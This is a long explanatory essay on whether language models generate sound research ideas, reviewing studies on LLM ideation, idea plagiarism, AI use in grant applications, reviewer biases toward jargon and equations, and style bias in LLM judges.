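For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited over 100 NLP researchers to write ideas and to review human and LLM ideas without knowing which was which. The reviewers rated the LLM ideas as more novel and slightly less feasible. Nobody had tried any of the ideas at that point, though the result is often quoted as a sign that language models are good at having ideas.

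The follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), tested ideas by having 43 researchers carry them out. Each researcher chose a topic and received a random idea on it. People had written 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. The researchers could change details such as the dataset, but not the core method. They spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments, and then each wrote a short paper. Another 58 researchers reviewed the results without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives the average scores out of 10 for the 43 ideas before and after the experiments.

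| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | LLM ideas, before | LLM ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

After the experiments, scores fell more for the LLM ideas than for the human ideas on all four measures, and each difference was statistically significant. This is strong evidence that the first readers had overrated the LLM ideas. Before the experiments, the "effectiveness" score was a guess about whether the method would work. Those guesses were about right on average for the human ideas but nearly two points too high for the LLM ideas.

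The evidence that the human ideas ended up better is weaker. If the 181 reviews are treated as independent data points, the human ideas score significantly higher on everything except novelty. But four or five people reviewed each project, so reviews of the same project are not independent. The analysis should compare projects instead, and with only 43 of them, none of the differences in final scores is significant.

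Si and colleagues removed one project from the study because the person assigned to it found the idea so vague that carrying it out would have meant inventing the method. That was sensible, because the result would have measured the participant's idea instead. But it also means that an idea with no definite method, which is what an undefined linking claim produces, could not receive a low score in the study.

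Almost any NLP method takes in text and produces an output that a researcher can score, so even a bad idea gets a result, though a disappointing one. A cross-field idea may produce no result at all, as would happen with the correlation in the *Viburnum* proposal. Reviewers overrated the LLM ideas even in a field they knew well. They may do worse when they know only one of two fields, though neither study tested this.

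### Borrowed novelty

Some of the ideas that reviewers judged novel may have come from other people's work. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, gave 13 experts 50 documents written by language models and told them to assume plagiarism and look for the source. Thirty-six were new proposals on NLP topics, made with the Stanford system. The other 14 were examples that earlier researchers had published to show what their systems could do.

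A document got a 5 if its method matched one or two earlier papers point for point, and a 4 if much of it mixed two or three earlier works without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the earlier papers' authors, who confirmed 12 cases, or 24% of the 50 documents. The figure was 36% when it included cases in which the authors couldn't be reached. Five of the 14 published showpieces were confirmed cases, compared with seven of the 36 new proposals.

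In the Stanford system, a model already searched for similar papers and discarded proposals that were too close to one. This step removed only about 1% of proposals.

The experts had no human-written proposals to search in the same way, so the study doesn't show that people copy less. Readers also find more resemblances when they are looking for a source. Confirmation by the original authors guards against the weakest claims of copying, although authors may be quick to see their own ideas in other people's work.

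Copying is nearly the opposite of the failure in the *Viburnum* proposal. A proposal that follows a published method point for point is likely to be coherent, because somebody has already made the method work. But readers may miss both failures because they lack the relevant knowledge. A reader who doesn't know the earlier paper thinks the copied idea is new, much as one who doesn't know how Gaia's errors arise thinks the *Viburnum* proposal might correct them. Few readers know the literature of two distant fields, so copying could be even harder to recognise in cross-disciplinary proposals.

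### Planning somebody else's idea

In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues gave people and models the same ideas and compared their plans, whereas the studies discussed so far tested whether models could come up with ideas. Experts supplied the title, background and goal of eight projects, ranging from the dark matter around distant galaxies to the debris that a laser leaves on an optical surface. For every project, one researcher and three mid-2025 chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek) each wrote a one-page plan.

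Four physicists scored the 32 plans blind. The human plans averaged 3.52 out of 5 and the AI plans 3.51. The AI plans did worst on feasibility, timeline and awareness of risk, where the human plans scored only slightly higher. Two newer language models scored the same plans and gave the AI ones about a point more than the human ones.

The results differed widely between projects despite the tie. The physicists preferred the human plan in five of the eight projects, and the AI plans won mainly where the human plan was thin. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.95 between the human plan's score and the AI plans' lead over it. Much of that correlation comes from how the lead is calculated, which is the AI score minus the human score. If every AI plan had received the same score, the correlation would have been −1.

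The experts had already given every project a sensible goal, so these plans were unlikely to fail for lack of a link between disciplines. But the study helps explain why an incoherent proposal can look professional. If a model can write a one-page plan about as well as a working physicist, a competent plan is weak evidence that the idea behind it is sound.

### A pull towards the familiar

Most researchers who use a language model ask it for help with a grant application on a subject they already work on, rather than asking it to combine seven strangers' publications. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on 11 August 2026, examines the effects of this use. It covers 5,700 confidential applications and 131,000 public awards, according to Times Higher Education's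 *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026). The applications came from two large US universities and went to the National Science Foundation (NSF) or the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

Qian and colleagues estimated how much of each abstract a language model had written or revised from the frequency of words that models favour. They then measured how distinctive the abstract was. Software turned each abstract into a list of numbers (a vector), and the distinctiveness of abstract *i* was its average distance from the *N* abstracts that the same agency had funded the year before:

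$$d_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(1-\frac{v_i\cdot v_j}{\lVert v_i\rVert\,\lVert v_j\rVert}\right)$$

Here $v_i$ is the vector of abstract *i*, and the fraction is close to 1 for abstracts with similar content. NSF awards with high use of language models (the 75th percentile) were about 5 percentile points less distinctive than those with low use (the 25th percentile). For NIH awards, the difference was about 4 points. These figures compare projects by the same researcher, so the difference isn't just because conventional researchers use language models more.

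A drop of 4 or 5 places in 100 is modest, and it could come from wording alone if language models make everyone's writing sound alike. To check, Qian and colleagues had a model rewrite abstracts from 2021 while keeping the content the same. The wording changed a lot, but the average distinctiveness barely changed, so the drop seems to reflect a difference in the research itself. Using a model may still not be the cause, because researchers may use chatbots for routine applications and write the more adventurous ones themselves.

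A low distinctiveness score also doesn't prove that a proposal is sensible, because a proposal that mixes the terms of several fields can score lower than one that stays in a single field. Suppose an agency funds equal amounts of botany, with the vector (1, 0), and astronomy, with the vector (0, 1). A pure botany abstract has an average distance of 0.5 from the funded work. An abstract that is half botany and half astronomy, with a vector of about (0.71, 0.71), has an average distance of only 0.29. Real vectors have hundreds of dimensions and may behave differently.

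The study also found that applications with more signs of LLM use were not systematically further from the same researcher's earlier applications, which makes the ordinary explanation more likely. Researchers seem to have stayed with their own subjects and moved a little closer to what the agency already funds. Kargupta and colleagues' test also supports this explanation. When Qwen3-14B could pick any field for inspiration, it chose computer science for 947 of its top ideas, out of at most 1,200.

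Yet language models are also more likely than human researchers to base an idea on the need to connect separate strands of work. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) identified the four to eight earlier papers that had probably inspired each of 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences. Nine language models then proposed their own ideas from the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers. The need to connect separate strands was the main motivation for 12.1% of the human ideas, compared with 47.1% to 64.2% of the ideas from each model.

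Part of this difference may come from the prompt, which told the models to look for gaps across the papers they had been given. The papers in each set were closely related, so most of these ideas connected similar work. Both findings can therefore be true. A model given a few closely related papers tends to propose combining them, which produces a safe idea close to existing work. When the papers are about shrubs, crime and star catalogues, the same tendency produces the *Viburnum* proposal.

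The habit doesn't have to produce superficial ideas. Chen and colleagues had another model flag ideas that merely stitched topics together, and it flagged 20.6% of the ideas from the small Qwen3-8B but only 0.1% of those from Claude Sonnet 4.6. This suggests that crude stitching is largely a weakness of smaller models. However, the sets contained related papers, so the result is little evidence of how Claude would handle unrelated ones.

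### Ideas that a computer can check

The strongest evidence that generated ideas can hold up comes from mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026), about 45% of them came with proof code in Lean, a programming language whose software rejects a proof if any step doesn't follow from earlier steps by fixed rules.

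Language models can clearly find new and valid ideas, including some that people had sought for decades. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

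The model did not succeed every time. It had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026). So roughly nine problems in ten led to nothing that OpenAI posted. With a proof checker, this failure rate does little harm. In the base-rate formula, a perfect checker has a true negative rate of 1, and the share of sound cases among those accepted becomes

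$$\frac{b\cdot\mathrm{TPR}}{b\cdot\mathrm{TPR}+(1-b)(1-1)}=1$$

for any base rate *b* above zero, as long as the checker accepts something. A model could be wrong 999 times in 1,000, and every proof that passed would still be valid. Without such a check, errors get through more easily. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026).

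Mathematics also differs in that a link between fields can itself be proved. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s by proving, in the case the theorem needed, a connection between elliptic curves and modular forms, which had once seemed to be quite separate subjects. A claim linking shrubs and telescopes is about the world, so deduction can't establish it without measurements.

The mathematics results therefore show that language models can do more than rearrange familiar phrases. They don't show that a model will reject a bad combination of ideas, because the problems came from mathematicians who had good reason to think them worth solving.

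### Can retrieved papers do the same job?

Outside mathematics, the usual substitute for a proof checker is retrieval. A system searches a database of papers and gives the model relevant passages, so that the idea rests on published evidence. *IdeaScientist* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a database of 2.77 million research ideas, each split into a problem, a difficulty, a gap in earlier work, an insight and a proposal. One part reads closely related papers to find out why existing methods fail. A second looks for a mechanism that solved a similar difficulty in another field, and a third writes the proposal.

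The test used 277 machine-learning papers from 2026. Each system received a paper's problem and proposed a solution without seeing the paper, and a language model scored the proposals out of 100.

| Underlying model | System | Novelty | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code, a general-purpose agent | 51.9 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | IdeaScientist, without extra training | 69.8 | 72.2 |
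| GPT-5.4 | Codex, a general-purpose agent | 54.7 | 73.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | IdeaScientist, without extra training | 61.0 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | DeepScientist, the best earlier system | 43.8 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | IdeaScientist, with extra training | 68.8 | 64.5 |

IdeaScientist made the ideas much more novel but barely changed their soundness, which fell slightly with the two strongest models. In blind comparisons of proposals for 50 of the papers, people preferred the trained IdeaScientist to most of its rivals, though its lead over DeepScientist was not statistically significant. Nobody carried out the ideas, so these results come from judging proposals on paper, which overrated the LLM ideas in the Stanford studies.

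Some of the gain in novelty is close to automatic, because a mechanism taken from another field is likely to be new to the paper's own. When the system searched other fields instead of the paper's own, novelty compared with work in the same field rose from 36.3 to 67.0. The score rose only from 33.5 to 35.7 on a stricter measure, which tests whether a model could have worked out the same mechanism from closely related papers.

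The test also can't measure what retrieval itself contributes, because every system could search the same database and only the ways of using the retrieved papers differed. A direct test would run one system with and without the database and have experts in both fields check the claims that link the fields.

Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025), however, warn in *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation*, a survey of methods for improving generated ideas, that a model which relies heavily on retrieved papers drifts towards well-covered topics and small improvements. Searches usually return the papers most similar to the question, and those tend to come from the same field. They suggest also searching networks of concepts, since a chain of connections can lead from one field to another.

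*EvoSci* (Xiong, Ren and Xiong, 2026) describes a system that builds a network of concepts, connecting those from different disciplines if their vectors are similar enough. This finds concepts that people write about in similar ways, which is a reasonable place to look for an analogy. But two concepts can have similar descriptions even if neither affects the other. The main evaluation relied on language models as reviewers.

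Retrieval has not brought gains comparable to those in mathematics, and there is a basic reason to doubt that it could do so alone. A proof checker can test a new statement, but a database can only confirm what has already been published, and the claim that links the fields in a new proposal normally hasn't been. All eight papers behind the *Viburnum* proposal were real, and they could have supported accurate sentences about plants and about stars, though not necessarily a link between the two.

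Researchers can still use retrieved papers to test the assumptions behind a proposed link. Before anyone adapted the star-matching algorithm, a search could have found evidence that whale sharks keep their spots for years, which the method requires. A search on Gaia's basic angle could likewise have found papers that show no role for a shrub. But Arzoumanian and colleagues had to run the algorithm on photographs to find out how often it would match the right sharks.

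## Why do human reviewers miss a missing link?

A funder has to decide on a proposal before anyone has run the experiment that would test it. The funder usually asks a few specialists for written reviews and scores, and a panel then compares the applications. If a proposal combines two fields, the obvious choice is to find one specialist from each.

### Two correct halves

Suppose a funder sends the *Viburnum* proposal to an ecologist and an astronomer. The ecologist agrees that genomic data are noisy and that researchers should sample plants from different habitats, and the astronomer agrees that accurate measurement depends on calibration. Step 3 correlates the plants' markers with the errors in star positions. The ecologist doesn't know how astronomers record those errors and may assume they come in a form that can be matched to plants, while the astronomer may assume that geneticists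 have a standard way of doing the matching. If the review form asks each of them only about their own field, both can honestly give a good report without either of them addressing whether the markers are related to the errors.

This is one of the easier cases. The proposal contradicts what astronomers know about their own errors, so an astronomer who took step 3 literally could reject it without knowing any botany. A problem that depends on one fact from each field is harder to spot. An astronomer would know that Groth's star-matching algorithm assumes that two images differ only in scale, rotation and mirroring, and a marine biologist would know that a swimming shark bends. The problem appears only when someone puts these facts together, and two specialists writing separate reviews may never do so.

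Bammer, in *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded?*, argues that reviewers from a single discipline may be poorly equipped to judge how a proposal integrates its fields. Adding more such reviewers mostly solves a different problem, which is that reviewers disagree a lot. Yusuf (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, examined scores for 2,267 recent applications to two UK research councils. The average rank correlation was only 0.24 between two reviewers of the same application and 0.38 between two panel members.

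Averaging makes such scores more consistent. If *r* is the correlation between two single reviewers, the expected correlation between the averages of two separate groups of *k* reviewers is

$$r_k=\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

With *r* = 0.24, the formula gives agreement of about 0.49 for groups of three and 0.76 for groups of ten. These values are only approximate for ranks, because the formula is for ordinary correlations. The formula also measures only agreement, and ten reviewers can still agree closely when each has left the link for someone else to check.

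### An equation that meant nothing

Reviewers still have to form an opinion of the half they can't check. Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, tested what happens when that half is mathematics. The participants were 200 American adults from an online labour market who reported having a postgraduate degree, mostly a master's. Each read two abstracts from well-cited papers and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. One was about food sharing among the Meriam people of the Torres Strait, and the other about how a criminal record affects black and white job seekers.

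Eriksson picked one of the two abstracts at random and added a final sentence introducing a mathematical model of "sequential effects", with an equation. The sentence came from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything else the symbols could stand for.

| Field of degree | Participants | Average advantage of the abstract with the equation |
|---|---|---|
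| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 points |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 points |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 points |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 points |
| All | 200 | 4.7 points |

The advantage was statistically significant in the last two groups of readers and in the sample as a whole. Experience reading research didn't help. The effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read 10 to 100.

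The child-welfare proposal has more of the same kind of decorative mathematics. A social work reviewer who sees Fisher information and stochastic partial differential equations may well give the proposal a higher score, whereas a statistician would ask what the data and the unknown quantity are.

That is only an analogy, though. Eriksson added one meaningless sentence containing an equation to otherwise good research, so participants who ignored it still had a sound study to rate, whereas the mathematics in the child-welfare proposal is the method itself. The participants also received 50 cents for about five minutes' work, while a grant reviewer has time to look things up or ask a colleague. The result for science graduates is less clear than it looks, because with 69 people the true effect could be anywhere from about −6 to +3 points. Eriksson also acknowledges that people choose their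 degrees, so something other than mathematical training could explain the difference between the groups.

### Brain scans and circular explanations

A better-known set of experiments, which began with a 2008 paper by Weisberg and colleagues, used neuroscience. Readers learned about a psychological finding, such as that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it, and then rated an explanation of it. A good explanation gave a reason, for example that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. A bad one restated the finding, for example by saying that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Some versions of both also said that brain scans pointed to circuitry in the frontal lobe, which explained nothing further.

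The study tested 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups preferred the good explanations to the bad ones. Adding irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to the novices and the students, but not to the experts, who found good explanations less satisfying with the addition.

Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) tested this again in two ways in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*. In the first, 887 biology and biochemistry students at Göttingen each rated one version of the explanation above on a scale from −2 to 2. Adding neuroscience didn't make this example noticeably more convincing to them. It lowered the average rating of the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28 and hardly changed that of the bad one, from −0.04 to 0.07.

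The second was a preregistered online study of 430 people and 18 findings. The neuroscience did raise ratings among people with less expertise, and the effect shrank as expertise grew. In the fitted model, the effect reaches zero at about 3.3 on the study's six-level expertise scale, where 3 is a degree in natural sciences and 4 is a PhD in neuroscience or a related field. The model assumes that the effect changes steadily from level to level, so 3.3 is only a rough estimate. If it is about right, a general scientific education gives some protection, but perhaps not all that a reviewer needs.

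People were poor at telling good explanations from bad ones. On a scale from −3 to 3, the good ones averaged 0.89 and the bad ones 0.20, even though the bad ones weren't really explanations. Some neuroscientists with years in academia rated the bad ones 2 or 3. Specialists did better in *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?* (2019), which tested 580 people with graduate training in six sciences and philosophy. According to Väth and colleagues, experts in that study gave good explanations an average of 1.53 and bad ones −0.66, again with a lot of variation.

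The neuroscience effect seems real but mild. Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants that found a small, highly significant effect among laypeople. Whether the effect extends to other sciences is much less certain, and this matters more for proposals that could combine almost any fields. Earlier work had found that irrelevant terms from any more basic science, such as chemistry in an explanation of biology, also raised ratings. Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, could not reproduce this in three preregistered experiments, some with identical materials. They suggest that the effect may be weaker than people thought or changing over time.

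Another study from the same year did find an effect of jargon. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (2025) covers nine experiments with 6,698 people. Jargon made explanations harder to understand but more satisfying, likely because readers assumed it filled a gap in an otherwise incomplete explanation. When people first tried to produce an explanation themselves, they overrated poor explanations less.

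An ecologist reviewing a proposal may read that a "Bayesian hierarchical model" connects two datasets and assume that the term stands for reasoning a statistician would recognise. That assumption is usually fair in an honest proposal, and no one could read outside their own field without making it.

These experiments are still limited evidence about grant review. The participants rated how satisfying an explanation was, not whether to fund a project. The findings they read about were real, and psychology does involve the brain, so the extra sentence was irrelevant but not absurd. Most importantly, the participants were either novices or experts, whereas a reviewer of a cross-field proposal is an expert in one field and a novice in the other. The experiments didn't test whether expertise in one half of a proposal makes reviewers more careful about the other half, or whether finding their own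 half correct leads them to trust the author with the rest.

### Sokal's hoax

People were getting incoherent interdisciplinary texts accepted long before language models. In 1996 the cultural studies journal *Social Text* published an article that the physicist Alan Sokal had deliberately filled with nonsense. Its title included the phrase "transformative hermeneutics of quantum gravity". Eriksson takes the article's acceptance as proof that some experienced readers of research won't necessarily object to a text that makes no sense.

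The editors of *Social Text*, who were not physicists, accepted a hoax article by the physicist Alan Sokal even though they couldn't assess its physics. But this is little evidence of how well peer review works, because the journal didn't send articles to outside referees at the time. One acceptance also isn't enough to estimate how often this happens. That would require submitting many such articles, along with sound ones for comparison, to journals in several fields.

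Sokal also had to imitate another field's style convincingly and compile a long list of references, and few people would go to that trouble for a joke.

### When good writing was expensive

A competent proposal used to take weeks to write and require knowledge of the literature, so reviewers could treat one as some evidence that the applicant was careful and informed. Writing also gave applicants many chances to find their own mistakes. Somebody who spent three weeks planning how to correlate shrubs with stars would probably have noticed that there were no paired measurements to correlate.

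Polish is better evidence that a proposal is sound the more common it is among sound proposals than among unsound ones. The base-rate formula for accepted proposals also applies to polished ones. In an invented example, a quarter of proposals are sound, and 80% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones are polished. A polished proposal then has a 57% chance of being sound. If language models raise the polished shares to 95% and 90%, that chance drops to 26%, almost the same as the 25% chance for a proposal the reviewer hasn't read.

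Researchers have measured this in hiring. Narayanan, in *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, summarises a 2025 study by Cui, Dias and Ye of 5 million cover letters on a site for freelance work. Using AI raised an applicant's chance of a reply by 3.56 percentage points, a relative increase of about half, but the correlation between how well a letter was tailored to the job and whether it got a reply fell by 51%. Employers turned to applicants' work history instead. Grant reviewers read far more closely than someone hiring a freelancer, so the drop may be smaller for proposals.

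Geraint Rees, a vice-provost at University College London, expects something similar in research funding and calls it "quality compression". When every proposal is well written, "the quality floor rises, but the ceiling stays the same", as Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded* quotes Rees. The tools also do more than improve the prose. RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* describes AI agents that draw on a researcher's publications, the funder's criteria and earlier successful grants to come up with ideas and write complete applications. (RoRI is the Research on Research Institute, which studies how science is funded and run.)

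The number of applications to 12 funders rose 57% between ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and late 2025, according to RoRI's *AI agents pose existential threat to research funding*. In October 2026, the European Research Council (ERC) counted 7,710 applications for its Starting Grants, up from 4,807 a year earlier. It can award up to 373, so the success rate will be about 4.8%, down from 8.8%, according to Research POP's *ERC Starting Grant Applications Rise by 60%* (2026).

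It is less clear how much of this is due to AI. The ERC had just opened its Starting Grants to researchers up to ten years past their PhD, instead of two to seven. That change can't directly explain why applications for its Advanced Grants, which go to established researchers, rose 37% between 2024 and 2026 (The Brussels Times, *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit*, 2026), but factors other than AI can. At UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main British funder, applications grew by more than 80% over seven years while the number of awards halved, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*. Those years include a period before ChatGPT, and researchers who are turned down more often may apply more often. Rees and James Wilsdon, RoRI's director, write that nobody can yet pinpoint the effect of AI on application numbers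 or quality, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’*. They still expect reviewers to face so many good applications that their choices become largely arbitrary.

Evidence is mixed on whether polish from a language model still helps a proposal win funding. Times Higher Education reports that, in a study by Qian and colleagues, proposals to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) were more likely to be funded if they showed more signs of language model use, but proposals to the National Science Foundation showed no such pattern. The NIH result could mean that reviewers reward the style, or that early adopters of language models were already good at getting grants.

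Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, expect panels that can't rely on the writing to give more weight to preliminary data, established collaborations and past delivery. They object that all of these partly reflect earlier funding. They cite a Dutch study of early-career researchers with almost identical review scores, in which those who narrowly won a grant received more than twice as much further funding over eight years as those who narrowly missed one.

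Some of these substitutes test cross-field proposals much better than others. Preliminary data would be a very good test, since nobody could produce even one pilot correlation between shrubs and stars. But requiring it also shuts out people who have a sound new link and haven't had the money to try it. A track record wouldn't help, because it belongs to each field separately. An excellent botanist and an excellent astronomer could submit the *Viburnum* proposal together and list only real publications.

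### Reviewers also turn down sound ideas

So far, this suggests that reviewers are too easy on distant combinations. Records of what funders accept suggest nearly the opposite.

Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, analysed all 18,476 proposals submitted to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme from 2010 to 2014. Applicants describe each project with codes from a list of 1,238 research fields and give each code a percentage. The researchers borrowed a measure that ecologists use for the diversity of species and applied it to the codes. A proposal scores 0 if it stays in one field and up to 1 if it divides its effort evenly between very distant ones, so biology with art scores higher than biochemistry with genetics. For a score of *D*, their fitted chance of funding is

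$$P(\text{funded})=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,1.355+0.403D}}$$

This gives 20.5% at *D* = 0 and 14.7% at *D* = 1. The pattern held in nearly all fields and remained after controlling for the applicants' institution and the number of investigators.

The result doesn't show that the reviewers were wrong, because some of the rejected proposals may have deserved rejection. Bromham and colleagues mention that reviewers may not be equipped to judge every part of an interdisciplinary project, but also that such proposals may be less focused or of lower average quality. Their measure uses only the field codes, so it would give a sound combination of botany and astronomy the same score as an unsound one.

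*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) got closer to the cause with an experiment inside a real grant competition at a US medical school. The competition received 150 short proposals for research on endocrine disease. Each of 142 medical researchers scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, producing 2,130 scores. Applicants and evaluators did not know one another's names.

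Evaluators gave higher scores to proposals further from their own expertise. In the strictest analysis, the most distant evaluators scored proposals 0.86 points higher than the closest ones did. If distance only made people less certain, their scores would have varied more but had the same average. Boudreau and colleagues think that experts see more of a proposal's faults. This fits the worry about divided expertise, and the random assignment makes it better evidence than the equation or the brain scans. However, all the evaluators worked in medicine, a much narrower range than from botany to astronomy.

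The other result points in the opposite direction, because the most novel proposals scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel ones, after adjusting for features of the proposals and the applicants' publications. To measure novelty, a librarian gave each proposal keywords from the standard medical list, and the researchers calculated what share of the keyword pairs had never appeared together in the published literature. Most of the penalty fell on the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the more conventional proposals, a little extra novelty raised the score.

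Reviewers in the Stanford study gave the LLM ideas high marks for novelty itself, while Boudreau and colleagues' evaluators were rating impact. Boudreau and colleagues' novelty result also comes from comparing different proposals, since nobody can randomly make the same proposal more novel. They therefore can't rule out that very novel projects have poorer prospects on average.

Keyword pairs have the same weakness as the Australian field codes. Pairing shrubs with star catalogues would count as extremely novel, and so would pairing whale sharks with star catalogues before anyone had tried it. A reviewer who marks down both proposals for sounding strange will reject some nonsense without checking for a link.

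Such a habit lowers the number of empty projects that get funded, but not the share of funded projects that are empty. Suppose a funder receives 100 sound proposals and 100 empty ones, all of which combine distant fields, and its reviewers can't tell them apart. At the Australian rate for single-field proposals, it would fund about 20 of each. At the rate for the most interdisciplinary proposals, it would fund about 15 of each. The lower rate would avoid five or six empty projects but lose as many sound ones, and half of the funded projects would still be empty.

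## Can language models judge the proposals instead?

A language model's training text covers both botany and astronomy, so one model could in principle check both halves of a proposal and the claim that joins them. It would also cost far less than a panel of specialists. Researchers already use language models to score ideas, papers and grant applications, and they call a model used this way an LLM judge.

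ResearchTown's evaluation used one, but it relied mainly on the similarity between generated proposals and real papers. To calculate it, Yu and colleagues had a language model summarise the real paper as answers to the same five questions, and software turned every answer into a vector. If $u_i$ is the vector of the proposal's answer to question *i* and $v_i$ is the vector of the real paper's answer, the similarity is the average cosine of the angle between them:

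$$S=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\frac{u_i\cdot v_i}{\lVert u_i\rVert\,\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

This calculation needs a real paper for comparison, and a new combination of topics has none. For example, nobody has written a paper on *Viburnum* and star positions. The measure also mostly reflects a text's topic, so "genetic markers can correct star positions" and "genetic markers cannot correct star positions" would probably get similar vectors, although only the second is true.

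Proposals can be scored for quality without a matching paper. Yu and colleagues had a language model rate the novelty and feasibility of 1,000 generated proposals and the real papers behind them on a scale from 0 to 10. Two graduate students who had published in machine learning rated 40 of these proposal-paper pairs.

| Rater | Novelty, generated | Novelty, real | Feasibility, generated | Feasibility, real |
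|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 7.39 | 7.85 | 6.82 | 7.13 |
| Students | 5.50 | 5.90 | 7.98 | 7.85 |

The model scored novelty about two points higher than the students did, and feasibility about one point lower. Both rated the real papers as slightly more novel, but they differed on which set was more feasible. Yu and colleagues describe the correlation between the model's and the students' quality scores as low, although the two sets of similarity ratings agreed fairly well (a correlation of 0.61). Yu and colleagues suggest that novelty and feasibility are ambiguous and require expertise to judge. All of these ratings concern ordinary machine-learning papers, not the ten cross-field proposals.

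### The same idea in a different style

People tend to rate work more highly when it contains equations and jargon they can't check. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, tested whether LLM judges have a similar weakness. They took 600 ideas from papers at two machine-learning conferences, on subjects including biology, astronomy and economics, and had DeepSeek-V3 write 15 versions of each.

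| Versions | What changes |
|---|---|
| Original, paraphrase, plain | At most the wording |
| Verbose, grand, overconfident, novelty-stressing, application-stressing | The style, but not the content |
| Hollow, flawed, enriched | The content, by removing the support for the idea, adding a logical weakness or adding substance |
| Four mixtures | Several of these at once, such as hollow content in grand language |

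The judges scored every version for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity. They did this once with no background reading, once with a fixed set of abstracts from the idea's field, and once with abstracts retrieved for that idea.

Ji and colleagues define three measures. The style bias index (SBI) is the average change in score when only the style changes. If $J_s$, $J_p$ and $J_0$ are the scores of the styled, paraphrased and plain versions, it averages

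$$|(J_s-J_0)-(J_p-J_0)|=|J_s-J_p|$$

The plain version cancels out, so the index is the average gap between the styled version and the paraphrase. It doesn't show whether grand language raises or lowers a score, and any random variation in a judge's scores would count as bias.

The substance recognition rate (SRR) is the share of pairs in which the version with better content gets the higher score, for example plain over hollow. The adversarial win rate (AWR) is the same share for harder pairs, in which the better content is written in plain language and the worse content in persuasive language. A tie counts as a failure in both. A judge that gave every idea a 7 would have a perfect SBI of 0, but its SRR and AWR would also be 0. OpenReviewer, a model trained to review papers, came close to this when given the fixed set of abstracts. Its SBI was 0.08, and it never gave the better version a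 higher score.

The four general-purpose judges averaged 0.57 for SBI, 0.50 for SRR and 0.55 for AWR. One judge accounts for much of the poor result, as the averages over the three kinds of background reading show. The "corrected" columns refer to Ji and colleagues' proposed method for reducing the bias.

| Judge | SBI, direct | SBI, corrected | SRR, direct | SRR, corrected | AWR, direct | AWR, corrected |
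|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.83 |

Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, almost never scored the better content higher. Excluding it raises the average SRR to 0.62 and the average AWR to 0.70. The smallest model in the table did best on both measures, so size is a poor guide to performance here.

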